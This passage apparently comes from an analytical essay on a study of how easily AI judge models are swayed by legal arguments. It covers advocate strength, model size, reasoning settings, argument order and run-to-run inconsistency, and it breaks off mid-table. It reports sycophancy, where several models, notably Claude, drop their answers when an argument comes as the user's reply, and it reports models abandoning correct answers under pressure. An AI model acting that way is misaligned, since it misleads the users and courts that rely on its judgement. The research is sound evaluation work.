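The second figure in each cell serves as a rough repeat of the experiment, because the advocates wrote new arguments for it. No set-up's average changed by more than three points, and the correlation between the two sets of averages is 0.91. GPT-5 nano at its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest average both times. The particular arguments the judges read therefore don't explain most of the differences between judge models, though the cases and the four advocates were the same both times.

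### When the advocates were most unequal

The averages include pairs of advocates who were about equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were usually the most evenly matched, and for most judge models the widest gap was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The highest pairwise score for each set-up is therefore a kind of worst case, where a highly competent advocate faces a much weaker one.

These scores ran from 0.1311 to 0.4052, so the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. The average over all 40 was 76%. Luck inflates these maximum scores, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower, especially for the judge models with small gaps.

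Only one of the 40 scores is above 90%, that of the chat version of DeepSeek in the trials where the advocates had seen the summary. The same judge model reached 89.7% with the other set of arguments. Each of the 40 scores is the highest for its set-up, so no other pair of advocates passed 90% before any judge in the main experiment. The press gave a lot of attention to the top of this range. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* reports that the stronger advocate won more than 90% of the time "in some match-ups", and Legal Futures gives 90% for "the more extreme contests".

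Only DeepSeek's chat version sided with the stronger advocate nine times in ten, though Suttle writes that the "most persuadable models" do. DeepSeek's reasoning version came next at 87%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 85%.

Judge models with similar averages can treat a badly outmatched party differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have nearly the same averages, at 60% to 63%, but in the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 73% to 79% of the time before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% to 73% before Gemini 3 Pro. A party with a much weaker advocate might therefore do better before Gemini 3 Pro, although each of these figures is based on little more than 100 trials.

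### Larger and smaller models

The large closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) had similar scores, from about 0.10 to 0.13, and the stronger advocate's mean win rate was 61%. If the trials are treated as independent, two averages based on 600 trials each must differ by roughly five or six points to pass the usual significance test. The largest difference among these models' six set-ups is just over three points, so a court has no good reason to prefer one of the three models based on the averages.

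The large open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B, scored from about 0.14 to 0.20, with a mean win rate of 67%. The small models varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning on had the highest average in the study, and GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting had the lowest.

The Irish Times reported that larger, more capable models tended to be "somewhat less persuadable". This mostly holds for the closed models, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had one large and one small model. Comparing each company's two models at their higher reasoning settings, and again at their lower ones, gives 12 comparisons across the two sets of arguments. The larger model had the lower score in nine. Two of the three exceptions involve GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting. In the third, Claude Haiku (62.5%) and Claude Sonnet (62.8%) nearly tied.

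These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, though. The widest gap is between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which belong to different generations and so may differ in much more than size.

The two Qwen3 models are a cleaner test of the effect of size because they belong to the same generation and one is four times the size of the other. The larger model was more persuadable in all four comparisons, by one to eight points. The two Mistral models are also small by the study's definition, but at 60% to 62% they were about as hard to sway as GPT-5.1.

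An agency could not reliably predict how persuadable a model is from its size. A small model's low score is also not a reason to choose it if the model can't weigh arguments.

### More and less reasoning

The large closed models scored lower with more reasoning in five of six comparisons, as earlier work by Zhao and colleagues would predict. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro with the first set of arguments, where its scores at the two reasoning settings differed by only 0.2 points.

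The small closed models, by contrast, became easier to persuade with more reasoning. Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano all scored higher, though Claude Haiku's average rose by only 0.3 points with the second set of arguments, while Flash-Lite's rose by 5.5 points with the first. Qwen3-32B also became easier to persuade with reasoning on, but Qwen3-8B became slightly harder to persuade. DeepSeek's two versions tied on one set of arguments, and the reasoning version scored four points lower on the other.

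Suttle and Lillis count Mistral among the models that were more persuadable with reasoning, but their table hardly supports this. Magistral Small, the reasoning model, scored 0.1 points higher than Mistral Small in one condition and 0.8 points lower in the other.

More reasoning went with a higher score in ten of the 20 comparisons and a lower score in nine, with one tie. Suttle and Lillis report a statistically significant difference in one case, GPT-5 nano with the second set of arguments, where the stronger advocate's win rate rose from 58.0% to 63.5%. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result.

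Reasoning may still have real effects in opposite directions. It might raise a small model's score by enabling it to compare two arguments at all, and lower a large model's score by leading it to form its own view. The settings could also matter, since the large closed models still reason at their lower setting. If the set-ups all judged the same trials, comparing their decisions trial by trial could detect smaller effects than comparing their averages.

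### Which models "every major AI model" covers

Scottish Legal News also wrote that "every major AI model tested" was susceptible to persuasion. This is accurate, but the study did not test every major model. The judges came from six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, in China. Suttle and Lillis did not test xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama, Moonshot's Kimi or Anthropic's larger Opus models. The 20 set-ups used at most 12 different models, counting the two DeepSeek versions separately, and several of those share a developer and probably much of their training.

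All the judge models date from 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, served only as an advocate. The experiment probably took place largely between 13 November 2025 and 9 March 2026, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote arguments for it. The first date is that of the GPT-5.1 version OpenAI lists, and the second is the deadline for leaving Gemini 3 Pro given in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*.

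Developers have since replaced most of the closed models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still available, as is the newer Haiku 5.5. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 nano on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, and it names GPT-6 models as their replacements. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies".

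The DeepSeek models are harder to identify, because Suttle and Lillis call them only "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", and DeepSeek can change the model behind each name. In April 2026 it switched both names to its new V4-Flash model and announced that they would stop working on 24 July. The main trials almost certainly used an earlier model, since the preprint also appeared in April. But if the researchers ran any follow-up trials with DeepSeek after the switch, those trials tested a different model under the same name.

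Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the main experiment on models released in 2026. The closest test is in the researchers' follow-up trials, where they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the original prompts for the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, but they did not report a persuadability score for it.

It is therefore unclear whether the models now in use are easier or harder to sway. The low scores of the large closed models might suggest that persuadability falls as models improve, but the Qwen results are a reason for caution. Even the best of the large closed models favoured the stronger advocate about 60% of the time. Researchers could test a newer judge model without the retired advocates by giving it the same 1,200 arguments about the same 15 cases, and its score would be directly comparable with those in the table.

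## Whether a judge that resists is thinking for itself

In the two-sided trials, where a judge model read an argument for each party, some of the smallest models, including GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting and the two Mistral models, looked the hardest to persuade. Most research on persuading models would predict the opposite. When Zhao and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another, the weaker ones were persuaded more often, and the persuader's capability mattered much less.

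Suttle and Lillis suspected that these models couldn't tell which argument was stronger. If so, a single unopposed argument should persuade them easily. They checked their existing results case by case for signs of this, then ran new trials with only one argument.

### How often the judges preferred one party

A judge model with its own view of a case should keep favouring the same party, whoever argues for it. Suttle and Lillis checked each of the 15 cases for a statistically significant preference. With about 40 trials per case, a judge has to decide for the same party roughly 27 times to reach significance. A judge that decided at random would on average show such a preference in fewer than one of the 15 cases.

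Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had a significant preference in 11 to 13 cases, depending on the reasoning setting and the set of arguments. GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting had a significant preference in eight cases with the first set and six with the second. Its decisions were therefore not purely random, but they were much less settled than those of the other two models.

The number of fixed preferences is ambiguous by itself, because a judge model that follows the better advocate will also have few. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B had only seven for the first set of arguments, and it was one of the easiest models to persuade. GPT-5 nano is unusual because neither the party nor the advocate predicted its decisions very well, which leaves more room for the influence of chance or irrelevant features of the prompt.

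The party that won the real case always came first in the prompt. Since these were hard cases, a judge model with its own views should favour the first party in some and the second in others. The large closed models did so, and across both sets of arguments, 64 of their 143 significant preferences (45%) were for the real winner. This also makes it unlikely that they were simply recalling the outcomes from their training.

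Magistral Small, Mistral's reasoning model, had eight significant preferences with the first set of arguments, all for the second party. With the second set, it favoured the second party in eight of 11 cases. Position bias seems to explain this better than a view of the law that repeatedly favoured the losing side.

Suttle and Lillis admit that the overall pattern is not strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off had the most preferences, 14 with the first set, although it is a small model. Qwen3-8B had 9 to 11, and they think it is probably harder to persuade than the larger Qwen model. But with reasoning on, 16 of Qwen3-8B's 20 preferences across the two sets were for the first party, so position bias could also explain these preferences.

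A preference also shows only that a model is consistent. That preference might come from legal analysis, a slanted summary, or a habit such as siding with the government.

### One argument against the judge's own answer

The one-sided trials tested the suspicion more directly. Each had three steps:

1. The judge model decided the case from the facts and the legal question, with no arguments.
2. In a fresh prompt, it received the same facts and question with one argument for the party it had decided against. The prompt did not mention its earlier decision.
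3. It received the same argument again, this time as the user's reply in a conversation that included its own first answer.

GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, wrote all the arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood in for Gemini 3 Pro as a judge. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the judge changed its answer.

| Judge model | More reasoning, argument only | More reasoning, own answer in view | Less reasoning, argument only | Less reasoning, own answer in view |
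|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 55 | 18 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 11 | 19 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | 46 | 76 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93 | 69 | 81 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 75 | 29 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82 | 63 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 53 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral | 86 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 78 | 81 | 84 |

When shown a single argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% to 11% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 6% to 19%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on reached 93%, and 16 of the 20 figures for the small models are 70% or higher. GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting and the two Mistral models changed their answers in 75% to 92% of trials, though they had looked as independent as GPT-5.1 in the two-sided trials. Firm opinions therefore can't explain their low scores there. This is the best evidence in the study that they had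 trouble comparing two arguments.

A judge who has heard only one side of a hard case has some reason to move towards it, so giving way to one argument is not a fault in itself. Nor does it prove that a model can't compare arguments. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek usually gave way to a single argument, but strongly favoured the better advocate when they read two. That suspicion fits only a model that gives way to one argument and responds little to the difference between two.

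Small models behave similarly on questions with right answers. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions, then argued against each answer for three turns, trying to correct the model if it was wrong and mislead it if it was right. On questions of professional knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, accepted 99% of the corrections but abandoned 97% of its right answers. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the corrections and abandoned 51% of its right answers, so it was at least somewhat better at telling corrections from misleading arguments.

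Tan and colleagues also compared real arguments with bare repetition of the claimed answer. Repetition misled the open-weight models 76% of the time, slightly more than logical arguments did (73%). Logical arguments misled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more often than repetition did (40% against 32%). If adding reasons to a claim makes no difference to a model, better reasons are unlikely to help an advocate much.

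Zhao and colleagues found another sign that models can be persuaded without following an argument. Persuasive messages succeeded 46% of the time alone and 66% when they included the persuading model's reasoning. Adding meaningless filler of the same length instead raised the rate to 62%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 71%. Content still mattered, because reasoning taken from a different model lowered the rate to 32%. In the legal trials, the 300-word limit made it hard for an advocate to win through length alone.

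### How much of this is ordinary inconsistency

Some of the changes would have happened without any argument, because models do not always give the same answer twice. The cleanest control is to ask the same question again without adding anything. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) included this control. Suttle and Lillis did not report one for the one-sided trials, but they did measure how often each judge model gave its usual answer to a case when it saw no arguments, which allows a rough comparison.

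If a model departs from its usual answer in a share d of its runs, two runs will disagree in at least d of trials, when the departures come from a few cases, and at most 2d(1 − d), when they are spread evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger thinking budget had a d of 8%, so asking it twice should produce different answers 8% to 15% of the time. It changed its answer in 7% of trials after reading the argument alone, so the argument may have had no effect.

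For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives an expected rate of 7% to 13% at the medium setting, where the observed rate was 17%, and 11% to 20% at the low setting, where it was 19%. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for most of these changes, but not for the high rates. GPT-5 nano is very inconsistent at its minimal setting, with an expected rate of 28% to 40%, but it changed its answer in 82% of trials.

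Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to change its answer in the same trials in both versions. With the larger budget, it changed its answer in 7% of trials in one version and 10% in the other, including 6% in which it changed its answer in both. An unusual first answer would produce this overlap, because both later prompts would tend to bring the model back to its usual answer.

### Why Claude gave way in conversation

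Suttle and Lillis expected a model to stick to its answer more firmly if it could see that answer. This held for GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B, but the Claude models changed their answers more often. The rate rose from 11% to 55% for Sonnet with the larger thinking budget, and from 29% to 88% for Haiku with reasoning off. The arguments were the same in both versions, so their quality can't explain the difference.

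Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when it has good reason not to. In the conversation, the argument appears as the user's reply, so it reads like the user's own opinion. In a two-sided trial, the user takes no side, so the model has no user opinion to agree with.

An experiment in Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) supports the idea that the form of a conversation matters. They showed eight models a rival answer with its reasoning, either in a user's follow-up message or beside the model's own answer, with the model asked to judge between them. Seven of the eight adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up. On average, models adopted it 56% of the time as a follow-up and 44% of the time side by side. When a user wrote that the answer "should be" a particular option and gave no reasons, models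 switched to that option 85% of the time. However, none of the eight was a Claude model.

The version of the one-sided trial that includes a user's opinion also shows the model its own earlier reasoning, and asking a second time may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues changed only whether the earlier answer was visible. They asked Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, about the latitudes of cities and then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing an earlier answer therefore doesn't generally make a model more likely to change it. This result is the reverse of Claude's, perhaps because the advice didn't come from the user, or perhaps because Gemma and Claude behave differently.

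A few more versions of the conversation would test the explanation:

- a reply that only asks whether the model is sure
- the same argument, attributed to the losing party's lawyer
- a weaker argument by GPT-4o for the same party

If Sonnet gave way about as often to a bare challenge or a weak argument as to a strong one, sycophancy would be the likely cause. If it gave way only to strong arguments, it may have found a real weakness in its reasoning by reading it next to a good reply. Attributing the argument to a lawyer would show whether Sonnet is influenced by the user seeming to hold the opinion.

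Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for factual questions in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, abandoned a right answer only 17% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When it had been wrong and received a note with evidence, it corrected itself 54% of the time. Its much higher rates in the legal conversations, 78% and 84%, are therefore probably due more to the arguments, or to weak views about the law, than to sycophancy alone.

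Suttle and Lillis cite SycEval, a test of sycophancy on mathematical and medical questions. It challenges a model's answer with four rebuttals of increasing strength, from plain contradiction to a made-up citation. *FIGS* (2026), a later test, criticises SycEval for counting every change between right and wrong as sycophancy, even when a model properly corrects a mistake. Telling sycophancy from correction is even harder in legal trials, because a split decision has no agreed right answer.

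More recent work also questions whether sycophancy is about pleasing the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. All four also followed false claims from other sources, and followed credible sources more often than the user. A user's false belief had about the same effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. That could explain the small models that gave way in both versions, but not why an identical argument moved Sonnet 4.5 five times as often in conversation.

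The origin of sycophancy is also less clear than Suttle and Lillis suggest when they blame the training that makes models helpful. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran SycEval and two other tests on three small open models at each stage of training. On SycEval, all three models abandoned right answers most often before any training in helpfulness. On the other two tests, sycophancy rose when the models learned from example conversations. Later training on people's preferences between answers raised it in only four of nine comparisons. The three models may not be a good guide to Claude, whose training data is not public.

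It may be hard to remove sycophancy without also making a model less open to good arguments. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. The trained model abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Shapira and colleagues found a similar difference between the newer Claude models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also followed a reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. A court that chose a judge model for its low sycophancy might therefore get one that is barely swayed by either party's arguments.

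Instructions might help a judge model resist users more selectively. In *SWAY* (2026), a prompt to reason step by step stopped Claude Sonnet from deferring to how a user phrased a question, and the model still responded to evidence. But the standard judge prompt in the Maynooth and UCD study already asks for step-by-step reasoning, so such a prompt may not protect a judge model from a user who argues back.

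### Why GPT-5.1 still favours the better advocate

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large closed models are hard to persuade mainly because they form their own views. The models' fixed preferences and low rates in the argument-only trials support this. However, when GPT-5.1 judged the most unequal pair of advocates, it sided with the stronger one 68% to 73% of the time.

These results are harder to reconcile than they look. The stronger advocate in that pair was almost certainly GPT-5.1, facing GPT-4o. Let y be its win rate when it argues for the party that the judge model would choose without any arguments, and x its win rate when it argues for the other party. Random assignment makes the two situations about equally common, so its overall win rate is:

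w = (x + y) / 2

Since y can't be more than 100%, x must be at least 2w − 100%. With w between 68% and 73%, the minimum for x is between 36% and 47%. If the sides were drawn unevenly, that minimum could be several points lower. But when the same advocate argued unopposed against the judge model's view, it succeeded in at most 19% of trials, so its arguments apparently succeeded more often when GPT-4o argued for the other side.

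One possible explanation is that a weak argument harms the party it is meant to help. When no one argues for the party GPT-5.1 favours, it has to supply the reasons itself, and these may be better than GPT-4o's. Once GPT-4o has argued for that party, GPT-5.1 may treat that argument as the best case available and compare it with the other side's stronger one. It would then be setting aside its own view to decide which advocate argued better, although it was prompted to decide which party should win.

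Alternatively, the judge model may be less persuaded by an argument when the other side's is missing. Suttle and Lillis could test the first explanation by showing GPT-5.1 only GPT-4o's argument for the party GPT-5.1 already favours. If GPT-5.1 then switched to the other party more often than when it read no argument, the weak argument would be causing the extra switches.

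## How the order of the arguments changes the result

The judge prompt has to present one side first, but the order has no legal significance. A judge model should reach the same decision in the Colorado case whether it reads the state's argument before the law firm's or after it.

Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order with the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. They gave each judge model the same case and the same two arguments again, changing only the order of the parties. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of these trials, depending on the judge model.

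For most judges, the published percentages are consistent with 116 pairs of trials, which gives standard errors of three to five points. Suttle and Lillis chose these two advocates because they differed most in skill. If order matters even when one argument is clearly better, it should matter at least as much when the two are close.

Research on models that grade other models' answers supports this. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. The models were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were similar in quality. Even the best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult comparisons.

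### Whether the models would have changed their answers anyway

Some winners would have changed even without the swap, because the models do not always answer consistently. Suttle and Lillis used each judge model's consistency without arguments as a baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, but its decision changed in 18% of the swapped trials. Suttle and Lillis found a similar gap for almost every judge and concluded that order itself has a substantial effect.

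This comparison needs the same adjustment as the one-sided trials, because either of the two runs can depart from the usual answer. Suttle and Lillis don't make this adjustment, but their figures imply that ordinary inconsistency would lead two runs of Claude Sonnet to give different answers in 3% to 6% of trials, which is too few to explain the 18%.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the winner changed, followed in brackets by the range expected from ordinary inconsistency. The last two columns show how often the party whose argument came second won, across both orders.

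| Judge model | Winner changed, more reasoning | Winner changed, less reasoning | Second party won, more reasoning | Second party won, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 (3–6) | 16 (5–10) | 56 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (8–15) | 11 (11–20) | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 (7–13) | 14 (11–20) | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek | 24 (12–21) | 16 (8–15) | 43 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 (6–11) | 20 (12–21) | 59 | 55 |
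| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 (11–20) | 23 (10–18) | 59 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27 (15–26) | 26 (13–23) | 50 | 45 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31 (14–24) | 58 (28–40) | 46 | 49 |
| Mistral | 38 (29–41) | 35 (12–21) | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 (14–24) | 28 (17–28) | 42 | 44 |

Ordinary inconsistency could account for all the changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro at both settings and GPT-5.1 at its low setting. Six of the 20 rates fall within their range, and several others exceed it by less than the sampling error. The excess is clearest for Claude Sonnet, Mistral Small, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting.

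These ranges are only a rough guide, because they come from prompts without arguments. Two good arguments might make a case seem closer, and a model that gave consistent answers on the bare facts might then become less consistent. As a control, Suttle and Lillis could have run each prompt a second time with both arguments in the same order. They already had the prompts, so this would have taken only about 116 more runs per judge.

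The baseline probably also makes the models look too consistent. All 20 consistency figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 runs per judge, or seven per case. Over seven runs, a judge that chose winners by coin toss would score 66% on average. Without arguments, GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting scored 72% and Magistral Small 71%, so neither was far from guessing. In the reversal test, 58% of GPT-5 nano's winners changed, which is fairly close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. That 58% is the test's most striking figure, but it may have little to do with the order of the arguments.

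### Why the same prompt can produce two answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had already measured this inconsistency in models from 2024. They gave three models each of their 500 legal problems 20 times, in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. Claude 3.5 still named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the problems, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tested o1 on 50 of the problems, at its fixed temperature of 1, and its answer changed between runs on 14 of them.

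These figures are not comparable with the reversal rates, because a single unusual answer in 20 was enough to count a problem as unstable. At that rate, two runs of the same model would disagree only about 10% of the time.

The developers do not publish how they run their models, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest causes. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A company may also send identical requests to different servers, or divide the work between processors in different ways. In a close case, a tiny difference could change one word early in the analysis and, as a result, the conclusion.

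A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same problem, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. The Colorado case was one of 24 problems on which all three models gave inconsistent answers. They sometimes found that the state's restriction went further than necessary and sometimes that it did not. A losing party might find no legal error in such a decision, even though another run could have gone the other way.

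Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed Shull from office.

In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that subtle variations in the prompt affected the judgments of models interpreting legal texts as an ordinary reader would. Swapping the parties is one such variation, with the advantage that a researcher can check whether the resulting changes in judgment favour one position.

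### Which party the judge models favoured

If chance alone changed the winners, the changes should favour the first position about as often as the second. Position bias should make most of them favour the same position.

Suttle and Lillis write that eight judge set-ups had a significant position bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second, but their table supports only seven. They count Gemini among the three, although it chose the first party in 51% of runs, which is far from significant (p = 0.743). The other two are DeepSeek's reasoning version and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. Both Claude Haiku set-ups, both Mistral models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on favoured the second party.

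Suttle and Lillis's test probably misses some bias, because it treats all 232 runs as independent. When the same party wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so only the pairs in which the winner changes give evidence of position bias. Suttle and Lillis do not report how these pairs divided, but the published rates imply that Claude Sonnet with the larger budget had 21 of them, and that in 18 it chose whichever party came second both times. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 attempts, which is much stronger evidence of bias than the published p-value of 0.057, which just misses significance.

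By this count, at least 11 set-ups had a significant bias. All four Claude set-ups, both Mistral models and both Qwen3-32B set-ups favoured the second party, while both Qwen3-8B set-ups and DeepSeek's reasoning version favoured the first. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no clear bias. All the pairs come from the same 15 cases, so the list might change with other cases.

The order of the arguments mattered less than having a better advocate. When Claude Sonnet judged with the larger budget, going second instead of first raised a party's average chance of winning by 13 percentage points, while having GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o as its advocate raised it by about 47. Mistral Small had the strongest position bias, at 29 points. If a court always presented the appellant first, a bias toward the second party would consistently favour respondents.

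It is unclear whether the models were reacting to the order of the arguments or of the names. After the arguments, the judge prompt includes three requests to choose between the parties, each naming them in the order their arguments appeared. A model might give more weight to the last argument it read, or it might tend to pick the second of two names. Swapping the order of the arguments but not the names would help separate these explanations.

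It is also unclear from the published accounts how Suttle and Lillis ordered the arguments in the main experiment. They write in one place that they randomised the order, and in another that the party that won the real case always came first. Their prompt template fits the second description. By "randomised" they may mean only that either advocate's argument could come first, and Suttle mentions randomising only which advocate argued each side.

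This uncertainty matters for the case-by-case preferences. Position bias could explain why Magistral Small so often favoured the party that had lost the real case, but only if that party always came second. Position bias is less of a concern for the persuadability scores because the researchers assigned the advocates to parties at random. The uncertainty doesn't affect the reversal test, which includes both orders.

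### When the order of the evidence changes

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the order of evidence within a single case. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the passages in one order or the other, then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, the models also gave a rating after the first passage.

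Both models gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people showed the same tendency in an earlier experiment with the same cases. The table shows how many points higher the average final rating was when the incriminating passage came last instead of first.

| Who judged | Final rating only | Earlier rating as well |
|---|---|---|
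| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The order of the arguments had a much smaller effect on the newer model, but asking for an interim rating increased it. This matters for any system that makes a preliminary assessment before reading the whole file. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier rating, but they could not tell whether that was the cause or whether any extra question would have had the same effect.

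They also tried three alternative instructions, which asked the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. None removed the order effect. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, while asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by 0.39. However, the models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written analysis, like those the Maynooth and UCD judges produced, would have helped.

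The Claude and Mistral results in the reversal test are consistent with a tendency to give more weight to whatever comes last, but Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's reasoning version favoured the first party. A court therefore can't correct for order by assuming every model has the same bias.

### Running both orders and flagging disagreement

A simple safeguard is to run every case twice, once with each order of the arguments. If the same party wins both times, the system reports that result. If the winner changes, it reports that its answer depends on the order and passes the case to a person. Feng and colleagues use the same two-run method to measure how consistent AI evaluators are.

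In the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, this check would have flagged 11% to 18% of decisions by the large closed models and more than half of those by GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting. A court could use the flags to identify cases where a model's decision is unstable. It couldn't identify them from a single run, because the model writes a confident analysis whether or not its decision is stable.

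The check still lets some random decisions through, because a judge that tossed a coin would give the same answer in both orders half the time. Three runs in each order would be a much stricter test, since such a judge would give the same answer all six times only about 3% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also found that asking a model to write its own marking criteria before comparing answers reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16%, and that panels of several models improved results by up to 15%. More reasoning helped only a little. A panel might suit legal cases, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that different models mostly gave inconsistent answers on different problems. But the models could still share a bias from similar training.

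Running both orders does not stop a judge model from favouring the better advocate. Claude Sonnet with the larger budget sided with the stronger advocate in at least 85 of 116 trials between its most unequal pair, almost certainly GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Swapping the parties changed 21 decisions. Even if all 21 had originally gone to the stronger advocate, it would still have won at least 64 of the 95 unchanged decisions, or 67%. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 at its low setting gives at least 66 of 100. The unchanged decisions would all have passed the check, and so would any that rested on a slanted summary or a false citation, because those flaws would be present in either order.

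The check is also harder to apply to evidence than to arguments. Two arguments have two orders, but ten pieces of evidence have more than 3.6 million, so a court could test only a small sample.

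## What in an argument persuades an AI judge

GPT-5.1 might beat GPT-4o because it raises better legal points, or because it phrases the same points better. Assigning advocates to sides at random shows that a preference for one advocate must come from what Suttle calls the "form or content" of its arguments, but it doesn't show which.

It matters to a court whether new information or better writing persuades a judge model. Suppose that in the Colorado dispute over criminal records, only one advocate cites *Shapero*, the precedent that protects lawyers' letters to people who need legal help. If the model had not taken the precedent into account, the citation gives it new information that may improve its decision. But if both advocates cite *Shapero* and one just writes more fluently, the better writing gives the model no more information about the dispute.

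Fluent writing can also hide poor legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models attempted the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee found their style and language exceptionally good, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

### Giving the advocates the real arguments

The second set of arguments makes it possible to test whether GPT-5.1 wins by raising legal points that GPT-4o misses or by writing better. The advocates wrote this set after receiving a summary of both sides' arguments in the real case. Giving both models the same points should narrow GPT-5.1's lead if the lead comes from the points it raises, but not if it comes from better writing.

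The summary made little difference. Suttle and Lillis write that population persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but their table shows a fall in 13, a rise in six and one tie. None of the changes was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to six about one time in six. On average, the stronger advocate's win rate fell by half a percentage point. In the most unequal pair, it averaged 76% with either set of arguments.

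Lacking the points in the summary was therefore probably not GPT-4o's main weakness. GPT-5.1's legal content may still have been better, because it could have chosen the best points, applied them more carefully to the facts or added others.

Suttle and Lillis also ran a more sensitive test, in which two versions of the same advocate argued against each other, one that had read the summary and one that had not. They used two advocates and four judge set-ups, with 200 trials per judge. The table gives the percentage of trials that the informed version won.

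| Judge model | GPT-4o against itself | GPT-5.1 against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 56 | 52 |
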